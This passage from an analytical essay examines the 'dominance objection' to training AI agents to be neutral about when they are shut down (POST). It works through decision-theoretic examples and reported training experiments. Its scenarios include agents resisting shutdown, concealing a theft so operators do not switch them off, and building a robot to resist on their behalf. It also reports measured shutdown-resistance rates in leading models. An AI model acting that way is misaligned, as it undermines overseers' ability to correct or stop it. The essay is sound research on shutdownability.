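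The critic could instead rule out the unreasonable completions, but that requires knowing why the agent lacks certain preferences, as well as which ones it lacks. Ryan Doody gives an example in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*. A diner who cares about health and taste has no preference between any two of three desserts: apple pie, which is the tastiest and least healthy; blueberries, which are the healthiest and least tasty; and a cantaloupe cake that is slightly healthier than the pie and slightly tastier than the blueberries. There may be no way of weighing health against taste that puts the cake first, in which case a completion that puts it first would misrepresent her. Another diner could lack the same preferences for other reasons, and for him the cake might reasonably come first.

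### Completions when outcomes are uncertain

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a matching theorem for lotteries in 2004. It applies to preferences that are transitive but may be incomplete, and it needs two main axioms:

- *Independence*: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, it still does after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.
- *Continuity*: if the agent finds X₁ at least as good as Y₁, X₂ at least as good as Y₂ and so on, and the two sequences approach X and Y, then it finds X at least as good as Y.

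For any finite set of outcomes (and for some infinite ones), preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if a set of utility functions represents them. This means the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as much expected utility as Y. With finitely many outcomes, we can choose the functions so that each one preserves all of the agent's strict preferences. Each function then gives a completion, and the agent strictly prefers X to Y exactly when all of these completions rank X higher.

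But Independence is hard to combine with some plausible ideas about gaps. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, imagines a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what she has and trading two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between the two trades gives her an expected gain of one apple and one orange. If she values fruit by its expected quantity, she prefers the coin toss to what she has. Yet the coin toss will result in one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has. Thornley assumes that agents don't have preferences like this when he derives his condition on lotteries.

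A neutral agent violates Independence, as Thornley acknowledges, and it also violates Continuity. Suppose X gives a 99% chance of short-1 and a 1% chance of long-3, while Y gives a 1% chance of short-0 and a 99% chance of long-2. The agent prefers X because X is better at both lengths. It still prefers X if we raise the 99% to 99.9%, 99.99% and so on, and lower the 1% to match. As we do this, X approaches short-1 for certain and Y approaches long-2 for certain. Continuity would therefore require the agent to find short-1 at least as good as long-2, but the agent has a preferential gap between them.

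The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a neutral agent. To use expected utility, a critic first has to complete the agent's preferences between *trajectories*, then work out what the completion implies about lotteries.

### The paperclips lost by allowing shutdown

In Thornley's paperclip example, resisting shutdown yields 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing it yields 1.2, but the neutral agent allows it. If a critic completes the agent's preferences so that they rank outcomes by total paperclips, the agent has lost 0.6 expected paperclips.

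Total paperclips is only one of many completions. Let the utility of a short life be the number of paperclips in it, and let the utility of a long life be the number of paperclips in it plus a bonus *b*, which can be negative. Every value of *b* preserves the agent's preferences, since more paperclips are still better within each length. Allowing shutdown makes a short life 90% likely and resisting makes a long life 90% likely, so the expected utilities are:

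Allow: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (3 + *b*) = 1.2 + 0.1*b*

Resist: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (2 + *b*) = 1.8 + 0.9*b*

Resisting is worth 0.6 + 0.8*b* more than allowing shutdown. If *b* is 0, the agent loses 0.6 by allowing shutdown. If *b* is −1, allowing shutdown is worth 1.1 and resisting is worth 0.9, so the agent would lose 0.2 by resisting. The two are equal when *b* is −0.75. The agent's preferences don't favour setting *b* to 0 rather than −1.

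The loss also depends on which preferences we complete. The neutral agent strictly prefers the lottery it gets by allowing shutdown, and a completion has to keep every strict preference. So if we complete its preferences between lotteries, every completion ranks allowing above resisting, and there is no loss. We get the loss of 0.6 only if we set aside the agent's preferences between lotteries, complete its preferences between trajectories, and take expectations. A critic who thinks that all preferences between lotteries should come from expected utility will find this natural. But the agent didn't lose anything according to any preference it actually has, either between trajectories or between lotteries.

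### Hare's rule

Completions can also guide choice directly. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) discusses people who have no preference between two items even when one gets slightly better. One of the rules he proposes for them is *prospectism*, under which an option is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one completion of the person's preferences. Bales, Cohen and Handfield set out and criticise this rule in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*.

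Hare's rule permits the agent to either allow or resist shutdown in the paperclip case, because resisting is better when *b* is 0 and allowing is better when *b* is −1. Neutrality requires the agent to allow shutdown. An agent that followed Hare's rule and chose at random among permissible options would sometimes resist.

Making the agent give up more to resist doesn't help much. Suppose resisting means a million fewer paperclips at every length and raises the chance of a long life by only one in a million. If *b* is large enough, resisting still has the higher expected utility, so Hare's rule still permits it. This is less of a problem for people, since their gaps usually close when one option gets much better, which limits the reasonable values of *b*. A POST-agent's gaps never close, so its preferences don't limit *b*.

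Hare argues for his rule with an example involving two opaque boxes. A coin toss decides which box gets item A and which gets item B, and someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. You have no preference between A and B, even if one of them comes with a dollar. The right-hand box has the higher expected utility on every completion of your preferences, so the rule requires you to take it. Bales and colleagues object that however the coin landed, you don't prefer what is in the right-hand box to what is in the left. They think an option is permissible if, in every state of the world, its result is no worse than the results of the alternatives. They also find a stronger principle plausible: if some options pass this test and others fail, you should choose one that passes.

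They apply these principles only to states whose probability doesn't depend on the choice, which rules out bad arguments like the one for tax evasion. The length of the agent's life doesn't qualify in the paperclip case, because resisting shutdown changes the probability of each length. But we can describe the case using states that the agent doesn't affect.

| State | Probability | Allow | Resist |
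|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes early whatever the agent does | 10% | 1 paperclip, short life | 0 paperclips, short life |
| Shutdown comes early unless the agent resists | 80% | 1 paperclip, short life | 2 paperclips, long life |
| Shutdown comes late whatever the agent does | 10% | 3 paperclips, long life | 2 paperclips, long life |

The agent prefers the result of allowing shutdown in the first and third states, and has no preference in the second. So the stronger principle requires it to allow shutdown, even taking into account that resistance works. This is a better defence against Thorstad's comparison with tax evasion than comparing the options length by length. The critic disagrees about the middle row. By total paperclips, resisting gains 0.8 there and loses 0.1 in each of the other rows, which gives the net gain of 0.6.

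The stronger principle is controversial. Doody thinks it is false as a general requirement, although he also finds it implausible to call someone irrational for choosing an option that can't be worse than the others and might be better. Neutrality doesn't always match the view of Bales and colleagues either. If a short life and a long life replace A and B in the two boxes, the right-hand box is a dollar better at both lengths, so a neutral agent has to take it. Hare would also require this, but Bales and colleagues would permit either box.

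### No expected-utility completion matches Neutrality

If an agent ranks at least three lives of each length, no utility function on trajectories can both preserve its preferences within each length and agree with Neutrality in every choice between lotteries. This result is this reference's own. It means that such a neutral agent cannot be following a single completion that the critic hasn't thought of, even one with a different value of *b* or a more complicated utility function.

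Let *s* be any short life, and let *u* be a utility function that agrees with Neutrality. Compare a lottery that gives *s* with probability *p* and long-3 otherwise with a lottery that gives *s* with probability *q* and long-2 otherwise. The first is better at the long length and equally good at the short one. So the neutral agent chooses it for any *p* and *q* strictly between 0 and 1, which means that

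*p* × *u*(*s*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(long-3) > *q* × *u*(*s*) + (1 − *q*) × *u*(long-2).

As *p* approaches 1 and *q* approaches 0, the left side approaches *u*(*s*) and the right side approaches *u*(long-2). So *u*(*s*) is at least *u*(long-2).

If we repeat the comparison with long-2 in place of long-3 and long-1 in place of long-2, and let *p* approach 0 and *q* approach 1, the left side approaches *u*(long-2) and the right side approaches *u*(*s*). So *u*(long-2) is at least *u*(*s*), and together with the earlier comparison, this means the two are equal. Since *s* could be any short life, all short lives have the same utility, and the agent's preferences among them are lost. Swapping the roles of short and long lives shows that all long lives have the same utility too.

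Whichever utility function the critic picks, a neutral agent will do worse by that function in some choice. Suppose that *b* is −10, which strongly favours short lives, and that the agent could give up a paperclip to make early shutdown *more* likely. By default, it has a 10% chance of a short life with one paperclip and a 90% chance of a long life with three. Hastening shutdown would give it a 90% chance of a short life with none and a 10% chance of a long life with two. The neutral agent keeps the default, which has an expected utility of −6.2 under this completion, compared with −0.8 for hastening shutdown.

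The critic is right that neutral agents sometimes pass up expected utility, by any utility function that fits their preferences. But that is what it means to be neutral about length, so it would be odd to treat it as a defect that better training could remove.

### Neutrality+

A complete ranking can agree with Neutrality as long as it doesn't weigh trajectories by their probability in the usual way. Thornley needs such a ranking because Neutrality alone often doesn't determine what an agent should choose. In one of his examples, an agent can *exploit*, which earns $1 at the first timestep and nothing at the second, or *invest*, which earns nothing at the first and $3 at the second. There is a 1% chance that shutdown comes before the second timestep. Exploiting earns more if it does and investing earns more if it doesn't, so Neutrality doesn't determine which option is better.

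Under *Neutrality+*, the agent works out the expected utility of each option for each possible length of its life, adds these up without weighting them by how probable each length is, and chooses the option with the highest total. Exploiting yields 1 in the short life and 1 in the long one, for a total of 2. Investing yields 0 and 3, for a total of 3, so the agent invests. In the paperclip case, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2, so the agent allows shutdown.

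Adding utilities across lengths requires a common scale. Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory within each length, which gives it a separate utility function for each one. These functions don't determine how much a dollar in a short life counts compared with a dollar in a long one. To fix this, developers train the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries:

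- *Early*: a 50% chance of a short life with $1 and a 50% chance of a long life with nothing.
- *Late*: a 50% chance of a short life with nothing and a 50% chance of a long life with $1.

If the agent is indifferent, an extra dollar counts equally at both lengths. Thornley calls this way of measuring the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Training the agent to choose at random between Early and Late isn't enough to make it indifferent, since it might have a preferential gap between them instead. Developers also have to train it to respond to improvements, for example by always choosing Early when its payoff rises from $1 to $2.

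The investment example shows how the proof of Neutrality+ works. We first make investing slightly worse, so that it yields $0 in the short life and $2.50 in the long one. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers the original. We then move $1.25 from the long life to the short one, so that each yields $1.25. The yardstick implies that the agent is indifferent to this change when the two lengths are equally likely, and Neutrality lets us choose those odds for the worsened option. The result is better than exploiting at both lengths, so the agent prefers it to exploiting and, by transitivity, prefers investing to exploiting. With more than two lengths, Thornley also assumes that an agent indifferent between two lotteries with the same odds of each length stays indifferent when both are mixed with a third.

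Every lottery over a given finite set of lengths has a total, so the agent can compare any two of them, which makes its preferences between same-length lotteries complete. If Thornley is right that deployed agents only face same-length lotteries, a neutral+ agent has no gaps between its actual options, and completing its preferences between them changes nothing. Its gaps between trajectories of different lengths matter in training, where the agent learns from them to ignore the odds of each length.

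Completeness doesn't bring back a preference about when shutdown happens. If we add the bonus *b* to the utility of every long life, the totals for allowing and resisting shutdown both rise by *b*, so the difference between them stays the same. Under expected utility, *b* was multiplied by 0.1 if the agent allowed shutdown and by 0.9 if it resisted, so adding it could change which option the agent preferred.

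Developers can still choose how much weight the agent gives each length of life. If they want it to act as though the short life were half as likely as the long one, they can train it to treat $1 in the short life like 50 cents in the long one. In the investment example, the agent would exploit if a dollar in the short life counted for more than twice as much as one in the long life. But these weights stay the same whatever the agent does and whatever the real odds are. With equal weights, it would invest even if early shutdown were 99% likely.

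### What could make one completion the right one

The critic still has to explain why a loss according to one particular completion should matter. Perhaps there is a fact about which option is better, despite the agent's gap. On the *epistemic view* of gaps, one of any two options is always better or they are exactly equally good, and people who seem to have a gap just don't know which. If so, there would be good reason to measure losses by a completion that got these facts right.

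The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang reject this view. Raz thinks two options can be incommensurable, so that neither is better, they aren't equally good, and there is nothing further to find out. Chang thinks options can also be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which Bales and colleagues describe as "rough equality". She argues that ignorance can't explain every gap. For instance, someone may know exactly how a cup of coffee and a cup of tea taste to her and still be unable to rank the two tastes.

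We can judge a gap that developers trained in deliberately without settling this debate. The agent may know that $100 is more than $1 and that its user would rather have the $100, but it chooses at random because its developers rewarded it for doing so. The gap also isn't much like parity. Thornley has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, but he would prefer pistachio if someone put raisins in the mint. No change, however large, gives a POST-agent a preference between lives of different lengths, and $1 is not roughly equal to $1 million. If there is a fact about which life is better, it is presumably a fact about which is better for the user.

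The agent's choices are poor evidence that it has a hidden preference of its own. The language model that Cullen and colleagues trained took the less valuable coin more than half the time, so judging by the majority of its choices, it preferred the worse coin. Researchers might still find something inside a model that represents the $100 as better. If that made the model reliably choose longer lives in new situations, the training would have failed. But if the model kept choosing at random, the finding would be about its judgements, not its preferences in Thornley's sense.

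The critic could instead appeal to what the agent would prefer on reflection. This doesn't help if reflection just means having more information, because an agent that knew exactly which life each option led to would still have no preference between a short life and a long one. In every state in the table above, a fully informed agent would not prefer resisting.

If reflection means forming new preferences, the agent's existing ones don't determine which it would form, since every value of *b* is consistent with them. The best argument for setting *b* to 0 is simplicity. An agent that counts paperclips within each length might naturally start counting them across lengths. This is a serious safety worry, because an agent that did so would resist shutdown in Thornley's example. But the fact that the agent might change in this way doesn't show that it loses anything now. Similarly, a referee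 who grew up supporting one of the teams might care who won if he stopped being impartial, but it doesn't follow that he loses out whenever he awards a penalty to the other side.

The last candidate is the completion that matches the preferences of the agent's designers. When the agent earns money for a user and its designers want her to have as much as possible, there is an obvious reason to rank lives by dollars, and the missing $99 matters. But that reason comes entirely from the people who want the money, and it would be just as strong if the ranking didn't complete the agent's preferences at all.

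The paperclip agent's designers never wanted a world full of paperclips, so their ranking doesn't preserve the agent's preferences and isn't a completion of them. If we rank the agent's options by total paperclips, it loses 0.6 when it allows shutdown, but neither the agent nor its designers rank them that way.

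## Value lost by the designer's standards

The people who built the agent in the opening case wanted it to make money, so they have an obvious complaint when it takes $1 and leaves $100 behind. But they also wanted to be able to switch it off, which is why they trained it to choose this way.

The designers have two rankings. Their *task ranking* orders outcomes by how well the agent did its job, measured here by dollars in the user's account. Their *overall ranking* also counts everything else they care about, such as whether the agent broke the law to get the money and whether they could have stopped it. An outcome may therefore be worse on the task ranking without being worse on the overall ranking.

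Whether people can stop an agent depends on what it would do if they tried. This can matter a great deal even if nobody ever tries, so designers will mostly use the overall ranking to compare designs. They can think their agent made a bad choice in one case and still be glad they built it to choose that way, much as a homeowner can be glad to have paid for fire insurance even though there was no fire.

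### A theft that costs $97

Thornley gives an example, Work or Steal, in which a neutral agent does badly for its user. Between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, the agent prefers the one that leaves more money in the user's account. It can earn $1 legally or steal $2, but stealing makes early shutdown very likely. If it is still running afterwards, it will earn another $100.

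| | Short life | Long life | Chance of long life | Expected takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 99% | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 1% | $3 |

The agent steals, because stealing brings in a dollar more at either length. By the task ranking, its designers lose $97.

The loss has a simple structure. Suppose the designers' preferred option gives a long life with probability *p*, and the agent's choice gives one with probability *q*. Under the designers' option, the long life is worth *L* and the short one *S*, and the agent's choice adds *g* to each. The designers then lose

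(*p* − *q*) × (*L* − *S*) − *g*.

For the theft, this comes to 0.98 × $100 − $1 = $97. A neutral agent takes *g* into account and ignores the rest.

If the agent's choices don't affect when shutdown comes, *p* equals *q* and the first term is zero. A neutral+ agent then maximises the user's expected takings, provided its designers weighted each length by its real probability, because the weighted total equals the expected value. The designers lose value only when a choice changes the odds of shutdown or when they got the weights wrong.

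Few choices leave the odds of shutdown completely unchanged, though, because people keep running agents that serve them well and switch off the ones that don't. Thornley doesn't count satisfying the user as resisting shutdown, and nobody would want to discourage it. A neutral agent may well satisfy its user, if it prefers to do so when comparing outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. But it won't give anything up to satisfy her just to be kept running.

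An agent that maximised the user's expected balance would choose Work in Thornley's example, but only because theft makes shutdown likely. Suppose a third option lets the agent steal the $2, spend 50 cents on covering its tracks, and keep its 99% chance of a late shutdown. The expected takings from this option are $100.50, so the maximiser chooses it. The neutral agent steals openly, because that brings in 50 cents more whether shutdown comes early or late. Most designers would put the hidden theft last in their overall ranking, even though it comes first in the task ranking.

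### Thornley's three replies

Thornley accepts that the theft is a downside of Neutrality. One of his three responses is that an agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes make choices that people dislike, whatever method its developers used. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone choose a method, because such choices lose much more value under some methods than under others.

He also points out that the damage is limited, because an agent that steals openly will then let people shut it down. That is a good reply on the overall ranking, where the alternative might be an agent that steals and can't be stopped. It is less comforting on the task ranking, because the user loses most from the early shutdown, while the theft itself made her a dollar richer.

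Shutdown ends the agent's trajectory, but the user's project can continue because the developers can start a new agent the next morning. If the replacement earns the $100 a week later, most of the $97 is delayed rather than lost.

Thornley's last reply is that developers can retrain the agent. In his example, they teach it to avoid illegal actions, which lowers the value of stealing at the first timestep from 2 to 0. Working is then better than stealing at both lengths (1 against 0, and 101 against 100), so the agent works. If another kind of reckless behaviour turns up, developers can shut the agent down and repeat the process. Only POST has to be right at the first attempt, and Thornley thinks its simplicity is reason for optimism.

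### What retraining can't teach

A penalty for theft works because it makes a life that includes theft worse than another of the same length. Any penalty worth more than $1 would be enough in this case. But the penalty doesn't teach the agent to care about the early shutdown, which is what made the theft so harmful to the user.

Suppose the agent can either send the user a daily report or skip it and do an extra dollar's worth of work. If it skips the report, she may get nervous and switch it off, with the same probabilities as before. Skipping a report isn't wrong in itself, but it costs her $97 in expectation. Once the developers noticed the problem, they could add a penalty for this too, but they would have to decide how large to make it. If skipping a report makes shutdown almost certain, a penalty of $98 is about right. With a more relaxed user, the same penalty would make the agent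 write reports that aren't worth her time.

An agent that prefers the life worth $101 to the life worth $2 has a preference between lives of different lengths, so it no longer satisfies POST. This rules out the simpler approach of training the agent to value a longer life.

A subtler approach is to penalise any action that makes early shutdown more likely than some alternative would. This could technically satisfy POST, because the agent would still compare only lives of the same length, based on what it did in each. But the agent would then be penalised for allowing shutdown and could avoid the penalty by resisting. Thornley's argument works only if resistance leaves the agent worse off for at least one length of life and better off for none, so he rules out a preference for resisting shutdown for its own sake.

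The developers could instead penalise the agent only for raising the odds of shutdown above some normal level, and give it no credit for lowering them. The agent would then be penalised for stealing openly but not for allowing an ordinary shutdown. But a theft that nobody discovers doesn't raise the odds of shutdown. The agent could avoid the penalty by spending 50 cents to conceal the theft, so the developers would have given it a reason to hide things from them.

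Retraining can remove particular bad habits, including some that lose a lot of value, but it can't make the agent weigh its own continued operation as the user would unless it also weakens the feature that keeps the agent from resisting shutdown.

### Damage that is not shutdown

Thornley defines shutdown narrowly, as the arrival of a particular signal that tells the agent to shut itself down. This keeps a neutral agent from being careless about its own safety, even though a broken robot is about as useless as one that someone has switched off. If a lorry wrecks the robot, its trajectory continues until the signal comes, but it achieves nothing in that time, so the agent has a reason to avoid the damage.

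In his example, Cross or Wait, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a busy road now or wait until it is clear. It knows the shutdown signal will come at timestep 5 whatever it does. If it crosses, it has a 50% chance of surviving and earning 1 at each of the four timesteps before then, and a 50% chance of being hit by a car and earning nothing. If it waits, it loses the first timestep and earns 1 at each of the other three. Crossing is therefore worth 2 on average, and waiting is worth 3. Both options lead to lives of the same length, so the robot can compare them in the normal way, and it waits.

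The designers therefore lose nothing here. The same goes for flat batteries, falls and software crashes, as long as they don't affect when the signal arrives.

But suppose the operators send the signal as soon as they see a wrecked robot. If the robot crosses, it now has either a short life worth 0 or a long life worth 4. If it waits, it almost certainly has a long life worth 3, with a tiny chance that an unrelated early signal leaves it with a short life worth 0. Crossing is better if its life is long and no worse if it is short, so a neutral robot walks into the traffic. The operators can prevent this by collecting the wreck without sending the signal. The narrow definition saves designers a good deal of money, but only if the operators stick to it.

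### Thorstad's safety tax

Thorstad calls the performance that developers give up for safety a *safety tax*, and argues that POST makes this tax high. To explain why, he compares the agent to a tax-dodger who ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. An agent that does as well as possible within each possible length of life similarly ignores the fact that it could have lived longer and done more.

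He illustrates this with a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time and picks up coins. A game lasts two timesteps, and pressing a button adds three more. If the agent presses the button, it has time to collect both coins. Otherwise, it takes what it can reach in two moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning often produces agents that press the button. An agent trained to have no preference about the game's length presses it about half the time.

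If the short game yields 1 coin and the long one yields *c*, the second agent averages (1 + *c*)/2 coins and loses (*c* − 1)/2. That is half a coin when *c* is 2 and 49.5 coins when *c* is 100. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, because *c* has none. The loss is always less than half of the coins on offer.

Neither agent loses any marks on *Usefulness*, the measure that researchers use to evaluate these agents. Usefulness is the expected fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a game of the length that it chose:

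Usefulness = Σ P(length *l*) × (expected coins at length *l*) / (most coins possible at length *l*)

The agent that presses the button half the time scores ½ × 1/1 + ½ × *c*/*c* = 1. If *c* is 100, an agent that always presses the button but misses ten coins scores only 0.9, even though it collects 90 coins and the first agent collects 50.5 on average.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* why their usefulness metric doesn't simply count the coins an agent collects. If it did, an agent could get the top score only by always choosing the longer game, which is the preference they want to avoid. Thorstad reads this as a compromise on the aim of pursuing goals competently. The metric is a sensible way to check that training has produced the intended kind of agent, but it doesn't measure what people lose by using that agent.

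However, the figure of (*c* − 1)/2 may not apply in deployment. In the gridworld, the agent knows exactly how long each game will last, so it picks a length at random. A deployed agent would instead choose between lotteries and follow Neutrality. If pressing the button used up a move it could have spent collecting coins, the agent would never press it and could lose nearly *c* − 1 coins, about twice as many as in Thorstad's example. In Work or Steal, the agent passes up 97% of what the user could have expected.

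Thornley answers this kind of argument using the philosopher James Joyce's case of paying a shady character to protect a parked car. The owner has a preference that makes paying sensible, but a POST-agent has no corresponding preference. Suppose that paying $10 cuts the chance of a $300 windscreen repair from 90% to 10%. Refusing then costs the owner $270 on average, while paying costs her $40. If she lends the car to a driver who doesn't care about windscreens and he refuses to pay, he makes no mistake by his own standards, but his refusal leaves her $230 worse off on average.

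A designer who wants the user to have more money loses value by their own standards when an agent with no preference about when it is shut down leaves the user with less. But the designer might still prefer this agent if agents that care about such losses sometimes resist shutdown.

### What the training experiments measured

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in nine gridworlds and scored them on Usefulness and on the entropy of their choices between game lengths. In their main example, the game lasts four timesteps, a button adds four more, and the coins are worth 1, 2 and 3. An agent with the maximum score on both measures presses the button half the time, takes the coin worth 2 in the short game and takes the coin worth 3 in the long one. The reward they used, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), is lower when an agent repeats a game length. They prove that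 any policy that maximises this reward over a series of two or more games gets the maximum score on both measures.

The trained agents learned to do roughly this. They also didn't need many more games than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins effectively, so Thornley and colleagues conclude that the "shutdownability tax" is small in this setting. But they are measuring how much extra training the agents need, while Thorstad is worried about the value that even a perfectly trained agent loses. Ignoring any discount for later coins, such an agent averages 2.5 in Thornley and colleagues' main example, when it could have had 3 by always pressing the button, and faster training wouldn't recover that 0.5.

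Cullen and colleagues repeated the experiment with neural networks. They trained agents for 100 million timesteps with each of two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, then tested them on gridworlds the agents hadn't seen.

| Agent | Usefulness | Entropy of choice between lengths |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
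| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised to find that the DReST agents were 11% and 18% more Useful than the ordinary ones. The ordinary agents had done better on the training gridworlds, and the researchers suggest that choosing at random may have kept the DReST agents from overfitting.

The DReST agent's higher collection rate benefits designers, but a fairly small difference in the coins available can outweigh it. Suppose an ordinary agent always chooses the long game and collects 67% of the coins there, while a DReST agent splits its time evenly between the long and short games and collects 74% of the coins in each. The ordinary agent collects more coins on average once the long game offers about a quarter more than the short one.

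The DReST and ordinary versions of the language model from the opening section both scored 1.000 for Usefulness, even though the DReST version took the less valuable coin 564 times out of 1,000. The lesser coin was worth between 30 and 50, and the better one was worth more, up to 55. If each value in the range was equally likely, they averaged 40 and 48. So unless the model's choices depended on how much the two values differed, the DReST version gave up an average of about 4.5 per puzzle, or 9% of what it could have had.

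Cullen and colleagues later trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about various tasks. They then tested whether training on choices between known lengths would carry over to choices between lotteries. In each of 500 test prompts, the model could make a longer life more likely by accepting a lower score at each length. This always raised the expected score, but Neutrality requires the model not to do it because the score at each length is lower.

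| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.620 → 0.297 | 59.4% → 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.418 → 0.227 | 53.0% → 0.0% |

In an earlier test, training reduced the rate at which a smaller model influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%, but the model might simply have become more random. The newer results are better evidence, because Llama's rate started below 50% and fell further, and Qwen's crossed 50%. Neither model is close to fully neutral unless we count only its most likely choice.

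Each of these improvements is also a loss on the task ranking. The test uses only cases where paying raises the expected score, so a designer who wanted only a high score would prefer the untrained models.

Cullen and colleagues also ran controls, including one where influencing shutdown was better at each length as well as in expectation. Neutrality requires the agent to influence shutdown then, and the trained Qwen model tended to do so, but the trained Llama model tended not to. Llama's designers would lose value that Neutrality does not require them to give up, which suggests that imperfect training may cause further losses.

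None of these experiments measures how well neutral agents do overall when the score also depends on how long they run. Cullen and colleagues leave that to future work. The safety tax can be large in examples designed to make it large, but we don't know how large it would be in ordinary work.

### When the price is worth paying

Thorstad thinks that whether developers should pay the tax depends on where shutdown resistance comes from and how common it is. To see how much depends on this, suppose that an agent has a probability *p* of turning out misaligned. If it is aligned, making it neutral costs *V*. If it is misaligned, making it neutral averts a harm of *D*. Neutrality is worth having when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*V*, which means when

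*p* > *V* / (*V* + *D*).

If *V* is the $97 from Work or Steal and *D* is $10,000, the break-even point is 97/10,097, or about 1%.

This calculation assumes that the designers care only about expected dollars and that they lose the $97 once. If the agent makes a hundred such choices before anyone retrains it, *V* is $9,700 and the break-even point rises to 49%. Thornley's retraining reply therefore matters a lot here, because retraining limits how many times the designers lose the $97, even though it doesn't remove the loss.

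The calculation also assumes that a misaligned agent would certainly do the harm without Neutrality and certainly wouldn't with it. If Neutrality only reduces the chance of harm by *r*, then *rD* replaces *D*. For instance, training lowered Qwen's probability of paying by 32 percentage points. If Neutrality lowered the chance of harm by the same amount, the break-even point would be about 3%. That figure is only an illustration, since Qwen was answering multiple-choice questions about scores.

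One reason *r* might be small even for a capable agent is that whatever spoils the agent's goals might also spoil its neutrality. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that training an agent to satisfy POST robustly may be as hard as aligning it. Thornley expects it to be easier, because developers can readily observe how long a trajectory lasted and reward the agent accurately. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing the two kinds of training. If they usually fail together, Neutrality is least reliable in misaligned agents, where designers most need it.

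The second is that neutral agents can have a reason to arrange resistance in advance. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent will have earned $2 by the time it faces a possible shutdown. It has an even chance of learning that it will stay on but earn nothing more. Otherwise, it will learn that it could earn another $3 but has an 80% chance of being shut down early. Before it finds out, it can build a robot that will resist on its behalf in the second case and cut the chance of early shutdown to 20%. A short life is worth $2 with or without the robot. But with the robot, a larger share of the long lives earn $5, so the average value of a long life rises from $2.50 to $3.33. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it is free.

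Thornley replies that the agent must be able to commit itself, or something it controls, before it learns the news. Otherwise, it will allow shutdown whenever resisting is costly, whatever the news is. The robot would also cost something, and a neutral+ agent that weights the two lengths equally would stop wanting the robot if it cost about 42 cents in each life. These points make the case less worrying, but they don't rule out such resistance.

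If the harm is a catastrophe, *V* hardly matters. With *D* at $10 billion, the break-even chance of misalignment is about one in a hundred million when *r* is 1, and one in a hundred thousand even when *r* is a thousandth. Nobody can estimate the chance of misalignment that precisely. Thorstad's objection has to be that agents which would cause a catastrophe and then refuse to stop are extremely unlikely, or that POST would do almost nothing to stop them. He argues that existing theorems and experiments give little support to fears of such agents, but that does not show that the chance of one is as low as one in a hundred million.

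Measured rates of shutdown resistance don't settle this, because they vary widely with the set-up. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found three leading models resisting in 88% to 95% of runs, and that a request to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3 but only to 72% for Grok 4. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of self-preservation rose from 2% to 83% when the context included a peer model. Schlatter and colleagues gave the models maths problems with no serious harm at stake, so their figures aren't estimates of *p* or *r*.

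### Designers with gaps of their own

Designers may not be able to put *V* and *D* on a single scale. A designer can be sure that $100 is better than $3, and that she wants to be able to switch her agent off, without having a settled view about how many dollars that ability is worth. If every value of *D* from $1,000 to $100,000 seems reasonable to her, her break-even probability of misalignment could be anywhere from 9% down to 0.1%. If she thinks there is a 3% chance of misalignment, she may have a preferential gap between the neutral design and the ordinary one, so whichever she builds, she hasn't chosen a design she ranks below the other.

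Groups have the same difficulty. The engineers, the company's lawyers and the user may each have complete preferences but disagree about how much control is worth. If the group prefers one design to another only when every member does, its preferences will have gaps, like those of the two friends who had to share a pizza.

But these gaps are between designs, and they don't justify the agent's choosing at random between $1 and $100. The designer clearly prefers $100, even when the agent would be shut down at a different time in each case. The agent's gaps lose nothing by her standards only where she has the same gaps. For example, suppose a user can't decide whether she would rather have her assistant spend an hour on her holiday plans or a day on her family tree. If it picks one at random and does it well, she has no complaint.

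Thornley mentions a more general use for conditions like POST, which he credits to Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Developers could use them wherever they want an agent to have preferences within each of several contexts but not between them. If people have no preference between the contexts either, the agent's lack of preference would match theirs. But people usually do have a preference about how long an agent runs, because when they give it a long job, they usually want it to finish.

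## Which loss makes the objection a real cost

Two arguments are called the dominance objection. The first is a prediction that an agent with gaps in its preferences will do worse by its own standards, notice this, and change itself until the gaps are gone. If this is right, designers should worry that their agent won't stay neutral. The second is a complaint that an agent that does stay neutral will keep passing up money, so the people who use it will get less than they could have had.

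In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen wants a shutdownable agent to be broadly capable and to remain willing to shut down as time passes. But the test of capability in his theorems is whether the agent foreseeably leaves *itself* worse off, so an agent can pass and still leave its user $97 worse off.

### The stability argument

Spelled out, the prediction goes like this:

1. An agent with preferential gaps sometimes ends up with one option when a plan open to it would have given it another that it strictly prefers.
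2. A capable agent will see this coming.
3. An agent that sees such a loss coming will change itself to avoid the loss, if it can.
4. It will do so by filling its gaps.
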